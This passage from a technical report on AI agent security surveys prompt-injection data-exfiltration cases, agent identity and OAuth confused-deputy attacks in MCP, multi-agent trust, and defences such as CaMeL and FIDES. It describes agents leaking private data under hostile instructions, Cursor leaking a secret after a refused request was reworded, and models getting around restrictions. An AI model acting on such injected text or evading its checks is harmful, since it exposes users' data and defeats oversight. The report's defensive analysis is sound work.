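The outsider owned the server here, so an ordinary request was enough, and no permitted service forwarded, stored or exposed anything on another's behalf. The rule was reasonable when someone wrote it and became dangerous without anyone editing it, much as Hardy's compiler became dangerous when Tymshare gave it a new license. Roth, Barron and colleagues had already found expired domains in the policies of ordinary websites, so this was a known way for such lists to fail.

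Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged it three days later. By the time Noma published its findings on 25 September, Salesforce had regained the domain, as SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* confirms. The company had also changed its software so that agents could not send output to untrusted addresses. The Hacker News (2025) reported that this restriction applied to both Agentforce and Salesforce's Einstein AI agents.

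The second measure is useful because it checks the agent's output before a browser acts on it. But it also relies on a list of trusted addresses, which somebody has to keep accurate. An expired domain on both lists would pass both checks.

### The five cases compared

| Case | What the rule permitted | What passed the data on | Who could read it | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Images from listed domains, including a Teams service | A preview function that fetched outside addresses | Whoever ran the outside server | Fix on Microsoft's servers in May 2025 |
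| Superhuman | Images from the Google Docs domain | Google Forms, which saved data from a link | The form's creator | Features disabled on the next working day, then several patches |
| Google Antigravity | Browser visits to a default list of sites | A listed site that logged requests | Whoever created the logging address | A warning to users; Google listed the problem as a known issue |
| Microsoft Copilot Cowork | Messages to the user without approval | Outside images in messages, combined with open download links | Whoever ran the image server | No fix reported; administrators can block downloads |
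| ForcedLeak, Salesforce Agentforce | Images from a domain that had expired | The domain's new server | The domain's new owner | Domain regained and agent output restricted to trusted addresses |

Security companies found all five, so the cases are no guide to how often criminals use such channels.

The categories overlap. A browser or message program loaded an image in four of the cases, so all four could be called "exposing". This section instead classifies each case by the function that bypassed the rule, because a company would have to block or replace that function. For example, blocking Google Forms, which the Superhuman attack used, would not have helped Microsoft, where the attack used the Teams preview.

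In all five attacks, the agent wrote private data into a web address. None of them would have worked as demonstrated if the agent had been unable to compose addresses.

### When the agent can only choose a link

Anthropic had built almost the same restriction into the tool Claude uses to read web pages. Anthropic's documentation says that Claude may not construct addresses dynamically and can open only those that the user provided or that came from earlier searches or page visits. Software outside the model enforces the rule, so text on a hostile page cannot make Claude break it.

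Willison tried the tool in the Claude app in September 2025 and concluded that an attacker couldn't use it to exfiltrate data, because Claude couldn't open addresses it had constructed itself. Anthropic, however, warned that some risk remained and advised developers to use the tool only in trusted environments or with data that wasn't sensitive.

In July 2026, the researcher Ayush Paul demonstrated the risk. The rule let Claude follow links on pages it had already fetched (Willison, 2026). If a page offers several links and the site's owner can see which one a visitor opens, the owner can learn something from the choice. Claude had access to memories of the user's past conversations, and its choices revealed the user's name, home city and employer.

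This case fits the definition of a channel because Claude could influence which page it requested and the site's owner could observe the request. Under a rule against composing addresses, Claude can still choose which existing link to open. One choice among eight links carries at most three bits, so four such choices carry up to twelve, enough to identify one of 4,096 possibilities. Even a single link can carry one bit, because the owner can see whether Claude opened it.

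By the same measure, though, Anthropic's rule greatly reduced how much data an agent could leak. The 1,000-character address in the earlier example carries 6,000 bits. An agent choosing among eight links would have to make 2,000 choices to send as much. The rule made it impractical to steal a whole mailbox, but an agent could still leak short details such as a name and an employer.

According to dyb, Claude had also worked out Paul's home town from the name of a school event, though Paul had never stated it. A filter that searched outgoing requests for facts in the stored memories would have missed the town's name, even if Claude had sent it in plain text.

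A web address is meant to carry information, since it tells a server which page the visitor wants. The post by dyb is therefore not quite right to call this a covert channel in Lampson's original sense, which is a path that nobody designed to carry information. The address is more like Lampson's bill, which the owner has to receive and which can reveal more than it should. This affects the remedy, because designers can try to eliminate an accidental side effect, but an agent that reads the web has to tell websites which pages it wants.

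Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally. It fixed this by stopping the tool from following links on the pages it fetches. Claude can still open addresses that the user has typed or that the search tool has returned. For typed addresses, this closely matches Lampson's masking, because the user determines what goes into the channel. Search results fit less well, since Claude still picks which to open.

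The fix makes the agent less useful. An agent that can't follow links has trouble with documentation spread over many pages, for example. The post suggests letting the agent follow links only on domains the user has named in the conversation. This would restore some of the lost usefulness, and a site the user had not named could no longer present the agent with a choice of links. It would not help if the user named a hostile site, or a respectable one where outsiders can post.

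### Checking the exact address

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why OpenAI did not rely on a list of trusted sites to vet the links its agents open. Redirects can take a request from a trusted domain to an untrusted one, as they can under browser policies. Strict lists also produce many false alarms, and OpenAI worried that users would learn to click through the warnings.

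Before an agent automatically opens a link, OpenAI's software checks the whole address instead of just the domain. It looks for an exact match in a record of addresses found by OpenAI's crawler, a program that explores the public web much as a search engine does. The crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts. If there is a match, the agent may proceed. Otherwise, the software tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

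The reasoning is that an address that was already public, independently of the conversation, is unlikely to contain the user's secrets, because someone other than the agent wrote all of it. The test doesn't check whether the site is trustworthy, because it is meant only to stop the address itself from carrying private data.

A related OpenAI document on prompt injection describes what happens when the software detects that something the assistant learned in the conversation would go to a third party. OpenAI either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer. Showing the information is better than a general request for approval because the user can see what would be sent, but it still depends on the user reading it.

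Such a check should have stopped or flagged the requests in EchoLeak, Superhuman, Antigravity and ForcedLeak, provided it covered the component that made them. Each address contained data from a private account, so a public crawler would have had no record of it. The image addresses in the Copilot Cowork case were also new, but Teams or Outlook requested them after the agent had finished, so a check inside the agent's own web tool would have missed them. Microsoft would have had to check the addresses in each message before sending or displaying it. The method is not designed for the upload to Anthropic's API, which carried the data in the body of the request rather than in its address.

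Embrace The Red notes that an attacker could still use permitted pages, those already in OpenAI's index, and learn something from which of them the agent visits. Rehberger described the idea in 2023, and OpenAI's technical paper on the check acknowledges it. Rehberger suggests that the software could keep a copy of each page for a few minutes or refuse to open the same address twice in a session. Either measure would reduce, but not eliminate, what an attacker could learn from a fixed set of pages.

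A good check also has to run everywhere a product opens links. OpenAI introduced an earlier version in December 2023, but Rehberger found ways around it and discovered that the company's Mac and iPhone apps did not use it. He considers the newer version a significant improvement but warns that some OpenAI developers may not know to apply it. Similarly, Superhuman's image policy did not cover its web search.

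### What the logs show

Lampson observed that customers generally see no sign when their data leaks, unlike when they receive bad results, which give them evidence for a complaint. A company that checks only its log of authorised calls often can't see a leak either.

A log of host names would have shown only that a Superhuman user's browser contacted Google, as most office workers' browsers do all day. PromptArmor found the stolen emails in the browser's network log, which recorded the full URL. A company would have had to keep logs on the user's computer or decrypt the traffic at its proxy to have the same record.

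In EchoLeak, even the full address would have shown only a request to a Microsoft service, with an outside address and the stolen data inside it. Microsoft's preview function contacted the attacker, so Microsoft was better placed than its customers to look for past attacks. Its statement that it had found no evidence of any carries some weight, while the same statement from a customer would mean very little. How much weight Microsoft's statement deserves depends on what records the preview function kept.

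An agent's activity log can be accurate but useless for recognising an attack. Copilot Cowork listed the steps it had taken, including the Teams message, but never displayed the message's hostile content, even to a user who clicked on the step.

With the Claude web tool, a full record of addresses and actions might not have been enough either, because each request opened a permitted page and the information was in the sequence of pages chosen. The post by dyb proposes an alarm for suspicious runs of requests to one site, but concedes that a person reading long documentation can produce a similar pattern. Paul's site also showed its instructions only to Claude, so an investigator who later opened the same page in a browser would have seen different content.

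To reconstruct a case like these, a company would have to save the text that the agent read, the full requests that followed, and any requests that the agent's messages caused in other programs. Such a log would contain much of the private data that the company is trying to protect, and probably the hostile instructions as well. The company would have to restrict access to it and be especially careful about letting another agent search it.

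## Internal services and the identity an agent acts under

The contract assistant reaches its mailbox, contract folder and ticket system through MCP servers inside the company, so these calls don't pass through the egress proxy. An outsider whose text reaches the agent can attack these services through the agent's connection, though companies often consider them safe because outsiders can't connect to them directly. The damage depends on what each service checks about its caller.

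### Services that trust the network

Some internal services accept requests without checking the caller's identity or permissions, because their developers assumed that only colleagues could connect. Putting such a service behind a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server doesn't necessarily add these checks. MCP's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional, so a server can follow the specification and still accept requests from anyone on the network.

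Bishop Fox's *Otto Support* describes a training exercise built around a vulnerable support assistant. Participants can send commands to the assistant's MCP server without involving the model, so teaching the model to refuse suspicious requests would not protect the server.

An outsider may also get the agent's own software to contact an internal service. To find out where to log in to a protected server, an MCP client fetches several web addresses that the server supplies. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that a malicious server can supply addresses inside the client's network. This is server-side request forgery, and one likely target is a cloud provider's metadata service, which can give credentials to programs running on the provider's machines. The guidance recommends refusing private addresses, applying the same check to redirects, and considering an egress proxy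 that blocks internal destinations.

Programs and files on the user's computer don't deserve automatic trust. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in Claude Code that let an attacker's files take effect before the user had agreed to anything. In one case, the settings in a downloaded project ran before Claude Code asked whether the user trusted the folder. Claude Code now waits for the user's agreement before processing such settings. Anthropic advises developers to treat local configuration and programs that listen for local connections with the same caution as requests from the internet.

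### Three ways to identify the caller

A service that does check its callers can only check the identity it receives. Companies have three main ways to supply one.

| Arrangement | What the service can check | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | Whether the agent may do this | Any employee can obtain whatever the agent can, and the log names only the agent |
| The user's own permissions | Whether the employee may do this | A stranger's text can use all of the employee's access, and the log names only the employee |
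| A separate agent identity, linked to the user | Whether the employee may do this, and whether this agent may do it for them | The service still can't tell whether the employee asked for it |

Because the contract folder uses a shared account, it could give an employee a contract she had no right to see. Service accounts were a problem before agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that developers create them with long-lived credentials and standing permissions that nobody reviews. It argues that agents are worse because they choose their actions from text the developer never saw and can delegate work to other agents.

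Using the employee's own permissions would stop her from getting that contract, but it doesn't help when the instructions come from a stranger. Ntousakis analyses an attack on the GitHub connector in which a user asks an agent to deal with the issues in a public repository. One issue, written by an outsider, leads the agent to read a private repository and copy personal information from it into the public one. GitHub accepts each call because the agent's key belongs to someone with access to both repositories.

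The definition of a confused deputy in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) requires that the user who started the task lacks the permission, so it would exclude this case. That definition is too narrow, because here the outsider lacked the permission.

If an agent has an identity separate from the user's, a service can check both the agent and the user. *AI Identity* (2026) describes an "on-behalf-of" token that names the two in separate fields. The agent obtains it by presenting its own credential together with the user's token. A ticket system could then let an employee delete tickets but block her assistant from deleting them for her. The company can also cut off the agent without locking out the employee. Anthropic, for example, can revoke Claude Cowork's session tokens independently of the user's own credentials.

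Even a perfect record of who delegated what to whom doesn't show that anyone wanted a particular action. SC Media's *After the identity fix* gives a hypothetical example in which a user asks an agent to summarize a PDF. Hidden text in the PDF leads the agent to change a customer's email address and reset the password. Every credential involved is valid and narrowly limited, but the user didn't ask for either change.

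The article proposes that the software around the model should sign a fingerprint of the user's request together with the operation the request calls for. Each tool would reject any other operation. This should stop the password reset, provided the software correctly identifies which operations the request needs. It would do less for the contract assistant, because creating a ticket is the right operation when an employee asks for one, even if the ticket contains another customer's prices.

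### Should an agent be a principal?

Anthropic has left open whether an agent should have a principal identity of its own or act as an extension of the user and inherit the user's permissions. It suspects the answer may be a blend of the two.

An independent identity can be useful when an assistant has no obvious user to inherit permissions from, such as when it sorts mail that arrives overnight. But if the company gave the assistant its own right to read every contract, it would in effect recreate the shared service account.

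The on-behalf-of token is one way to combine an agent's own identity with authority from a user. For work done while the user is away, *AI Identity* describes having the company's login system send an approval request to the user's registered device. This keeps a person involved, but people who approve nearly every request at their desks are unlikely to be more careful on their phones.

### Support tickets

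Companies invite outsiders to submit support tickets for employees to read, so tickets are an easy way for outside text to reach an agent. Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025), of the security company Cato Networks, demonstrated this on Jira Service Management, Atlassian's ticket system, in *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. Atlassian had released its own MCP server a month earlier.

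In the demonstration, an outsider submitted a ticket containing hostile instructions. A support engineer then handled the ticket using an agent connected through Atlassian's MCP server. The agent read internal data with the engineer's permissions and wrote it into the ticket, where the outsider could see it.

The engineer was allowed to read the data and to write in the ticket, so both checks passed. The data went out through the ordinary reply function, and a domain allowlist would not have stopped it because the agent only had to contact Atlassian. Willison compared the case with Atlassian's own description of the server, in which the company promised to keep data secure and within permissions. The data stayed within the engineer's permissions, but this did not protect it.

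Waizel and colleagues describe this as a general pattern, not a fault in one vendor's product, and report no fix by Atlassian. They suggest that companies block or flag remote MCP calls that create or edit anything, and blocking and flagging such calls is a feature of Cato's own product. Blocking these calls would have stopped the leak, but it would also have stopped any useful reply. Atlassian has published precautions for customers, including minimal access, human approval before changes, and logs of the agent's actions.

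Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes how outside text can pass through a company's internal services to a coding agent. Many companies automatically copy messages from Zendesk, a customer-support system, into Jira, an issue tracker. Developers connect Jira to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Anyone who emails the support address can therefore get text to an agent that has access to source code and a developer's files.

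Zenity's first test used Cursor's auto-run mode, in which the agent acts without asking for approval. Cursor refused when the ticket openly requested keys, but found and leaked a secret from the repository after Zenity reworded the ticket. Cursor could send the secret out in a web request or post it as a comment on the ticket. If the company synchronises tickets in both directions, the comment could be copied back to the customer-support system.

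In a second test, Cursor found dummy cloud credentials outside the project. The "External-File Protection" setting was on, but it did not prevent the agent from reading external files. Zenity had turned auto-run off for safety, so the agent still needed approval to send the credentials.

Zenity reported the problem on 27 June 2025. Three days later, Cursor replied that it was a known issue. Cursor advised users to connect only to MCP servers that access trusted content and to add sensitive files to the agent's ignore list. Zenity considers the ignore list a best-effort protection that isn't guaranteed to work.

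The advice about trusted content is hard to follow because a developer can judge whether Atlassian is a reputable supplier but may not know that another department has connected Jira to a public mailbox. The contract assistant creates the same problem even without such a connection. It uses the employee's credentials to turn customer mail into tickets, so another agent reading those tickets would see a customer's words under the employee's name.

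### Leaving the decision to the model

The security company Quarkslab built a mock medical assistant to show what happens when a tool relies on the model to enforce access rules. Patients log in and ask questions about their health. The model can call a tool that takes a patient number and returns that patient's history. In the first version, the tool returned any record the model requested, so a patient could see someone else's history by asking for it.

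Quarkslab then told the model, in its standing instructions, to access only the logged-in patient's records. The model refused the same request. But when the patient gave it a research document with a hidden instruction, it fetched the other patient's record. The model was Claude 3 Haiku, which is small and old. A current model would probably refuse more often, but the tool would still return whatever record the model requested.

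The fix was to have the tool compare the requested number with the patient's login session. With this check, the hidden instruction failed even under the original, weaker standing instructions. The tool could instead take no patient number and always return the record of whoever is logged in. This is preferable where it works, because the model can't pick the wrong patient.

Quarkslab concludes that this is an authorisation problem, which better prompts and smarter models won't fix. Anthropic has also seen its models get around restrictions without an outside attacker, which is another reason to make authorisation decisions outside the model.

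The rule was easy to enforce because each patient is allowed to see only one record, whereas an employee using the contract assistant may be allowed to open many contracts.

### The confused deputy in MCP

The security guidance for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) uses "confused deputy" for a more specific problem, which can occur without prompt injection. The current MCP specification dates from 28 July 2026, and the protocol's site lists only minor changes since. The specification relies on OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing a password. Once the user agrees, an authorisation server issues the program a token. The service that receives the token checks it and, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains, also applies its own local rules.

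The problem affects an MCP server that acts as a proxy between many clients and one outside service. The proxy identifies itself to the outside service with the same fixed client ID, whichever client it is serving. The attack then has four steps:

1. A user connects a legitimate client. The outside service asks for consent and leaves a cookie in the user's browser, recording that the user approved the proxy's ID.
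2. An attacker registers a new client with the proxy, gives a return address the attacker controls, and gets the user to click a link that starts a login for that client.
3. The outside service recognises the cookie and the ID, and skips the consent screen.
4. The proxy sends the login code to the attacker's return address. The attacker exchanges it for a token and can use the outside service as that user.

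The user consented to the proxy while using one client, and the attacker reuses that consent for another. The outside service can't distinguish the two requests because both carry the same ID. Close's argument about access lists applies here too.

The guidance requires the proxy to record which clients each user has approved, and to ask for consent itself before contacting the outside service. The consent page must show the client's name, the permissions it requests and the return address. The July specification also deprecates the automatic client registration that the attack needs. Proxies that still support automatic registration for older systems remain exposed if they don't ask users to approve each client.

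### Tokens for one recipient

A proxy might also forward the user's token unchanged to the next service. The Model Context Protocol forbids this "token passthrough" for several reasons. The next service may rely on the proxy to have already checked the token. Its logs may attribute the request to the wrong program, and limits that depend on the caller's identity may stop working. If several services accept the same token, an attacker who compromises one can use the token at the others.

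Under the current rules, a client must name the MCP server it wants a token for, and the server must refuse tokens that were not issued for it. A server that calls another service must get a separate token for that service, according to Model Context Protocol's *Security Considerations*. A company can therefore pass along a user's permissions without passing along the user's token. Model Context Protocol (2026) now also forbids a client from presenting stored credentials to any authorisation server other than the one that issued them.

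If an attacker compromised the contract assistant's ticket server, binding each token to one recipient would prevent them from using an employee's ticket token to open the contract folder. But the binding wouldn't affect what the assistant writes in a ticket after reading a hostile email.

The Agentic AI Foundation says the 2026 changes refine established OAuth practice and introduce no fundamentally new authorisation concepts. The changes usefully make it harder to use a credential in the wrong place, but OAuth was not designed to determine why a program made a request.

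### Agents that trust other agents

Some products divide a task among several agents, which can improve security. For example, one agent can read a hostile page and return only a few structured facts, so the main agent never sees the page's text. But Anthropic warns that the main agent may trust those facts more than it would trust the page, because they came from "us". An attacker who influences the first agent's report benefits from that extra trust.

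*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which an untrusted search agent shared a platform with an agent that controlled the locks in a house. Whenever the user searched for something, the search agent asked all the other agents to unlock the front door, and the lock agent did so. The paper also reports that indirect prompt injection could cause the same kind of failure, so the attacker doesn't need to supply an agent.

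According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever sent a prompt, so an agent treats a task from another agent as approved. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) adds that summaries can have the same effect as commands if an agent with more authority accepts them without checking where they came from.

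One remedy is to make an agent's authority traceable to the human who granted it. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) requires cryptographic proof of this at every step. Ordinary OAuth is a poor fit because, as *Overlaying Governance* (2026) points out, it was not designed to efficiently handle agents that delegate to other agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) surveys cryptographic methods for preventing an agent from passing on more authority than it received.

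Such a proof would have helped in the house if the search agent had no authority over the lock and the lock agent had checked. It would not have helped if the user had given the search agent permission to open the door for deliveries, and a false claim on a web page had then led it to conclude that a delivery had arrived.

Withdrawing authority is also harder with several agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes "orphaned instances", which keep running after someone has stopped the agent that started them. It argues that a change in permissions has to interrupt agents in the middle of a task, because permissions checked at the start may be out of date hours later.

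### When a summary becomes the user's request

A single agent can make a similar mistake with its own notes. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) studies a defence that derives an agent's permissions from the user's request. In the version tested, called Progent, a model reads the request and lists the permitted tools and argument values before any tool runs. Software outside the agent then enforces the list. A hostile email can't change the list if the model that writes the list sees only the user's words.

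Long sessions break that condition. When the conversation approaches the model's input limit, the agent's software has a model summarise the earlier part, a process called compaction. Claude Code and Codex inserted the summary as a user message in all 1,108 automatic compactions that Fei and colleagues recorded. Progent's next lookup of the user's request therefore returned the summary.

In one example, a user asked a banking agent about March spending. A transaction record contained an instruction to pay an attacker, and Progent blocked the payment. The summary later described the blocked payment as unfinished work, so Progent wrote a new list that permitted it and enforced that list correctly.

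By default, Progent writes its list once per session, which would have avoided this failure. But with a fixed list, the agent completed the user's second task in only 7 of 60 sessions, compared with 41 of 60 when Progent wrote a new list for each request, so Fei and colleagues used new lists. When a small model did the compaction, attacks succeeded in 31 of 100 cases with Progent and 33 of 100 without it.

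In a smaller banking test, the new list named the attacker's account in 16 of 30 cases when the summary appeared as a user message, and in none of 28 when the same summaries appeared as tool results.

Stronger models wrote safer summaries, but they rarely flagged the attacker's account as suspicious when it arrived as ordinary data. When it arrived as part of an instruction, they flagged it in 219 of the 220 summaries that included it. In another test, the user gave the agent a landlord's account number, and an attacker's notice gave a different one but contained no instructions. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Lists based on the user's own words never permitted payment to the attacker's account, while lists based on the summary permitted it in 91% of cases with one list-writing model and 59% with another.

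### Why a better summary is not enough

Fei and colleagues prove a limit on any authoriser that sees only text and has no separate record of who wrote it. Let *p* be the probability that it permits a payment to an account number from a genuine record, and *q* the probability when an attacker forged the record. Let *d* be the total variation distance between genuine and forged texts, which is 0 if the two have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. Then

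*p* − *q* ≤ *d*.

For any text *t*, the authoriser permits the payment with some probability *g*(*t*) between 0 and 1. Both *p* and *q* are averages of *g*, one over genuine texts and the other over forged ones. Because *g* stays between 0 and 1, these averages can't differ by more than *d*. If *d* is 0.1, an authoriser that accepts 95% of genuine records must accept at least 85% of forgeries. If the attacker imitates genuine records perfectly, the authoriser must accept forgeries as often as genuine records.

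Close observed that an access list must give identical requests the same answer. This result extends the point to similar requests, and it applies however good the summarising model becomes. It also explains why injected instructions are easier to spot than false data. A bank record doesn't normally contain orders to an AI agent, so an injected order looks odd, but a false account number looks like any other account number.

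Leaving the account number out of the summary doesn't solve the problem either. Of 410 banking lists based on summaries without the number, 78 still permitted the attacker's payment because they didn't restrict the recipient.

The proposed fix still gives the agent the summary, but gives the authoriser the user's original messages, each with a cryptographic tag that the software added on arrival. Before writing a new list, the authoriser verifies that the messages are genuine, complete and in order. If they aren't, it permits nothing. With this fix, no attacker's action succeeded in 40 attacked sessions, compared with seven when the summary served as the user's request and there was no such check.

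The fix can leave the agent almost as useful. When the agent also worked from the user's original messages, it completed 26 of the 40 tasks, compared with 27 without compaction. One attack still succeeded, but it had also succeeded before compaction.

OpenAI has made a related change to the component that reviews Codex's actions, which since 15 October 2026 has attributed these summaries to the assistant instead of the user. When Fei and colleagues altered a saved summary to say that the user wanted a payment, the older version approved the payment in 5 of 33 trials and the newer one in none. They warn that such labels may fail if the agent can edit the stored conversation, because an attacker could have the agent replay an old user message. Their own tags and counters are meant to detect such replays.

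The main experiments used replayed benchmark sessions and small models, and nobody has yet built the fix into a commercial product. The fix also can't protect a choice that the user leaves to a document. For example, if the user says to pay whatever account a notice lists, the authoriser needs to verify who wrote the notice.

Fei and colleagues' proof applies to any text that takes the place of the user's request, though they have not yet measured the effect on teams of agents. In Claude Code, the parent agent writes the first "user" message a sub-agent receives. An authoriser that treats this message as the user's request would accept anything the parent had copied into it from a stranger's email.

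## Capability-based security for agents

Hardy's solution was to use capabilities, so that the compiler would never have to choose between two authorities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and authorises its holder to use that resource in a particular way, such as writing to one file. Since 2025, several research groups have built agents on this idea or a closely related one. These agents resist prompt injection very well in tests, but they fail many ordinary tasks.

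### How capabilities protect the billing file

In Hardy's solution, the compiler permanently holds a capability to write to the statistics file. A customer who wants debugging output gives the compiler a second capability, to write to the file that should receive it. The compiler uses its own capability for statistics and the customer's for debugging output. It doesn't need to know the name of either file, and the operating system doesn't need to work out whose permissions apply, because each capability both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it.

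The customer at Tymshare knew the name of the billing file. In a capability system, he would also have needed a capability for that file to make the compiler write there, and nobody had given him one. The statistics file would have been safe from him for the same reason, even though the compiler could write to it.

The contract assistant could work this way too. An employee who wants a price list checked would give the assistant a capability to read one customer's contract. An attacker could name another customer's contract in an email, but the assistant would have no capability to open it.

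Capabilities replaced so many older mechanisms that Hardy's capability-based systems were usually smaller than comparable systems with access lists, though he had feared that capabilities would fill most of a computer's storage. He was less impressed by systems that added capabilities to traditional permissions, since some of them got more of the disadvantages of both than the advantages. Agent developers would mostly be adding capabilities to traditional permissions too, because the mailboxes and document services their agents use already have accounts and access lists.

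### Three objections, and an old attack

In 2003, Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished*, answered three common objections to capabilities.

Miller and colleagues argue that capabilities and access lists differ in how a program refers to a file. With an access list, the program supplies a name and the system looks up the permission separately, so the name can come from one party and the permission from another, as happened at Tymshare. A capability keeps the name and the permission together. The two systems can seem to record the same thing because both can be drawn as a table with a row for each program and a column for each file. An access list stores one column with the file, and a capability system stores one row with the program, but the table doesn't show how programs refer to files.

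In most capability systems, a program can pass a capability only to a program that it already has a capability to contact. If no path connects two groups of programs, passing capabilities cannot create one. This restriction addresses another objection to capabilities, which is that they spread uncontrollably because any holder can pass them on.

The third objection, that nobody can take a capability back, is literally true, but an owner can hand out a capability for a forwarder, which passes requests on to the real resource. When the owner disables the forwarder, everyone who relied on it loses access, including people who received the capability second-hand.

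The worry that capabilities will spread comes largely from an attack that Boebert described in 1984. A program without access to secrets has a capability to write to a public area of memory, and it stores a copy of that capability there. A program that can read secrets finds the copy and uses it to write the secrets into the public area, where the first program can read them. Miller and colleagues point out that this works only if programs can read and write capabilities as ordinary data. Most capability systems keep capabilities separate from data, so a program gains no new authority by reading data.

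API keys lack this protection. A key identifies an account and authorises its use, much as a capability does, but it is plain text that anyone can paste into a document. The thefts through Anthropic's API were essentially Boebert's attack: the hostile document contained the attacker's key, and the agent used it to upload the user's files. Anthropic's fix for Cowork restores the missing separation for one service by accepting only the session's own token, so a key that the agent finds in a document no longer works there.

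### "Capabilities" that are only switches

Developers of agent frameworks often use "capability" to mean an enabled tool, such as file access or web search. The POSIX standard for operating systems similarly uses "capabilities" for a fixed set of flags, one of which lets a program change the owner of any file on the system. Miller and colleagues object that such flags cannot express authority over individual files.

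Switching on a contract-reading tool has the same weakness, because it lets the agent read every contract the tool can reach. Switching off tools that an agent doesn't need is useful, but the remaining tools still carry ambient authority, as do the allowlist entries that Anthropic calls "capability grants".

### How CaMeL works

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, a design from Google DeepMind. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) wrote that he had seen "alarmingly little progress" in two and a half years, and that CaMeL was finally an exception.

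It builds on Willison's dual LLM pattern from 2023. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes the pattern as a privileged model that plans and can use tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model that reads the text but has no tools. The quarantined model's answers go into variables. The privileged model can refer to a variable by name, for instance to put its contents in an email, without seeing them.

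Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how CaMeL extends this pattern:

1. The privileged model receives the user's request and writes a program for the whole task in a restricted form of Python. It has not read any emails or documents at this point.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from an untrusted text, the interpreter has the quarantined model extract it in a fixed format, such as an email address.
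4. The interpreter attaches a tag to each value, recording its sources and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that examines the tool, the arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

The first three steps prevent an email from adding an action to the plan, but the email can still change the data that the plan uses. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss. Hostile text in the calendar can't add a second recipient, but it can change the content of the message. The risk is greater if the plan also looks up the recipient. Nikolaou and colleagues present a program that finds Bob's address in a channel's messages and writes to him. Anyone who can post in the channel could supply a different address, and the program would still run as planned. The tags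 let a policy block the call because the address came from an untrusted source.

CaMeL's tags are information-flow labels that record where data came from and who may receive it. The CaMeL paper calls them capabilities, but a program presents a capability in Hardy's sense to gain access to something, whereas a tag travels with data and restricts what a program may do with it.

### CaMeL's results and costs

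Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and Slack. The benchmark pairs these tasks with attacks hidden in the data that the tools return, then checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted.

*SecureClaw* (2026), which promotes a rival design, reports a rerun of CaMeL on the full benchmark. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when it was not under attack, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The rerun used an adapted version of CaMeL's published code, which may have caused some of the failures.

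Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, tested CaMeL with its policies on and off. They ran the 16 banking tasks three times each with GPT-5.2, and CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs with the policies off and 18 with them on. With MiMo-v2.5, turning the policies on reduced completed runs from 34 to 18. Across the two models, five attacks succeeded in 622 completed runs with the policies off, and none succeeded in any completed run with them on.

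The policies halved CaMeL's usefulness and stopped five attacks. This result is a weak reason for a company to leave them off, because AgentDojo is an easy test for an agent without policies. In about two thirds of the banking pairs, the attack needs a tool call or file that the user's task would never involve, so writing the plan first is generally enough to defeat it. Someone attacking CaMeL specifically would try to change the data instead.

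In two of the five successes, the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model could not know what the file would contain, so it wrote a small interpreter with an instruction for each tool. This was a sensible way to do the task, but it let whoever wrote the file direct all the tools, which the separation was supposed to prevent.

CaMeL also uses more tokens than an agent with no defence. For the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. Developers must also document the format of a tool's output in advance, because the program has to process that output before any model has seen it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), a study of CaMeL for teams of agents, treats this as a modest, one-time job.

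Separating the planner from the reader reduces an agent's usefulness less when the task is simple. Rahman and Kim found that this separation cut leaks to zero and preserved 90% of the agent's usefulness, but their agent only had to summarise a web page.

### FIDES and information-flow labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a design from Microsoft that centres on labels. Each piece of data has a label with two parts. The integrity part is either trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality part can be a list of the people who may read the data.

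When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is trusted only if both were trusted, and only people allowed to read both may read it. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of the two. FIDES treats a model's output as a combination of everything in the model's context.

Two policies use these labels:

- **Trusted action.** The agent may take a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced the decision.
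- **Permitted flow.** The agent may send data to a set of recipients *R* only if *R* ⊆ *S*, where *S* is the set of people who may read the data.

The permitted-flow policy limits what a hijacked agent can leak, but the agent might still do other damage, such as deleting files. The trusted-action policy prevents that, but it lets the agent disclose a secret if the decision to do so is based only on trusted data. Costa and colleagues say that requiring both policies gives strong guarantees.

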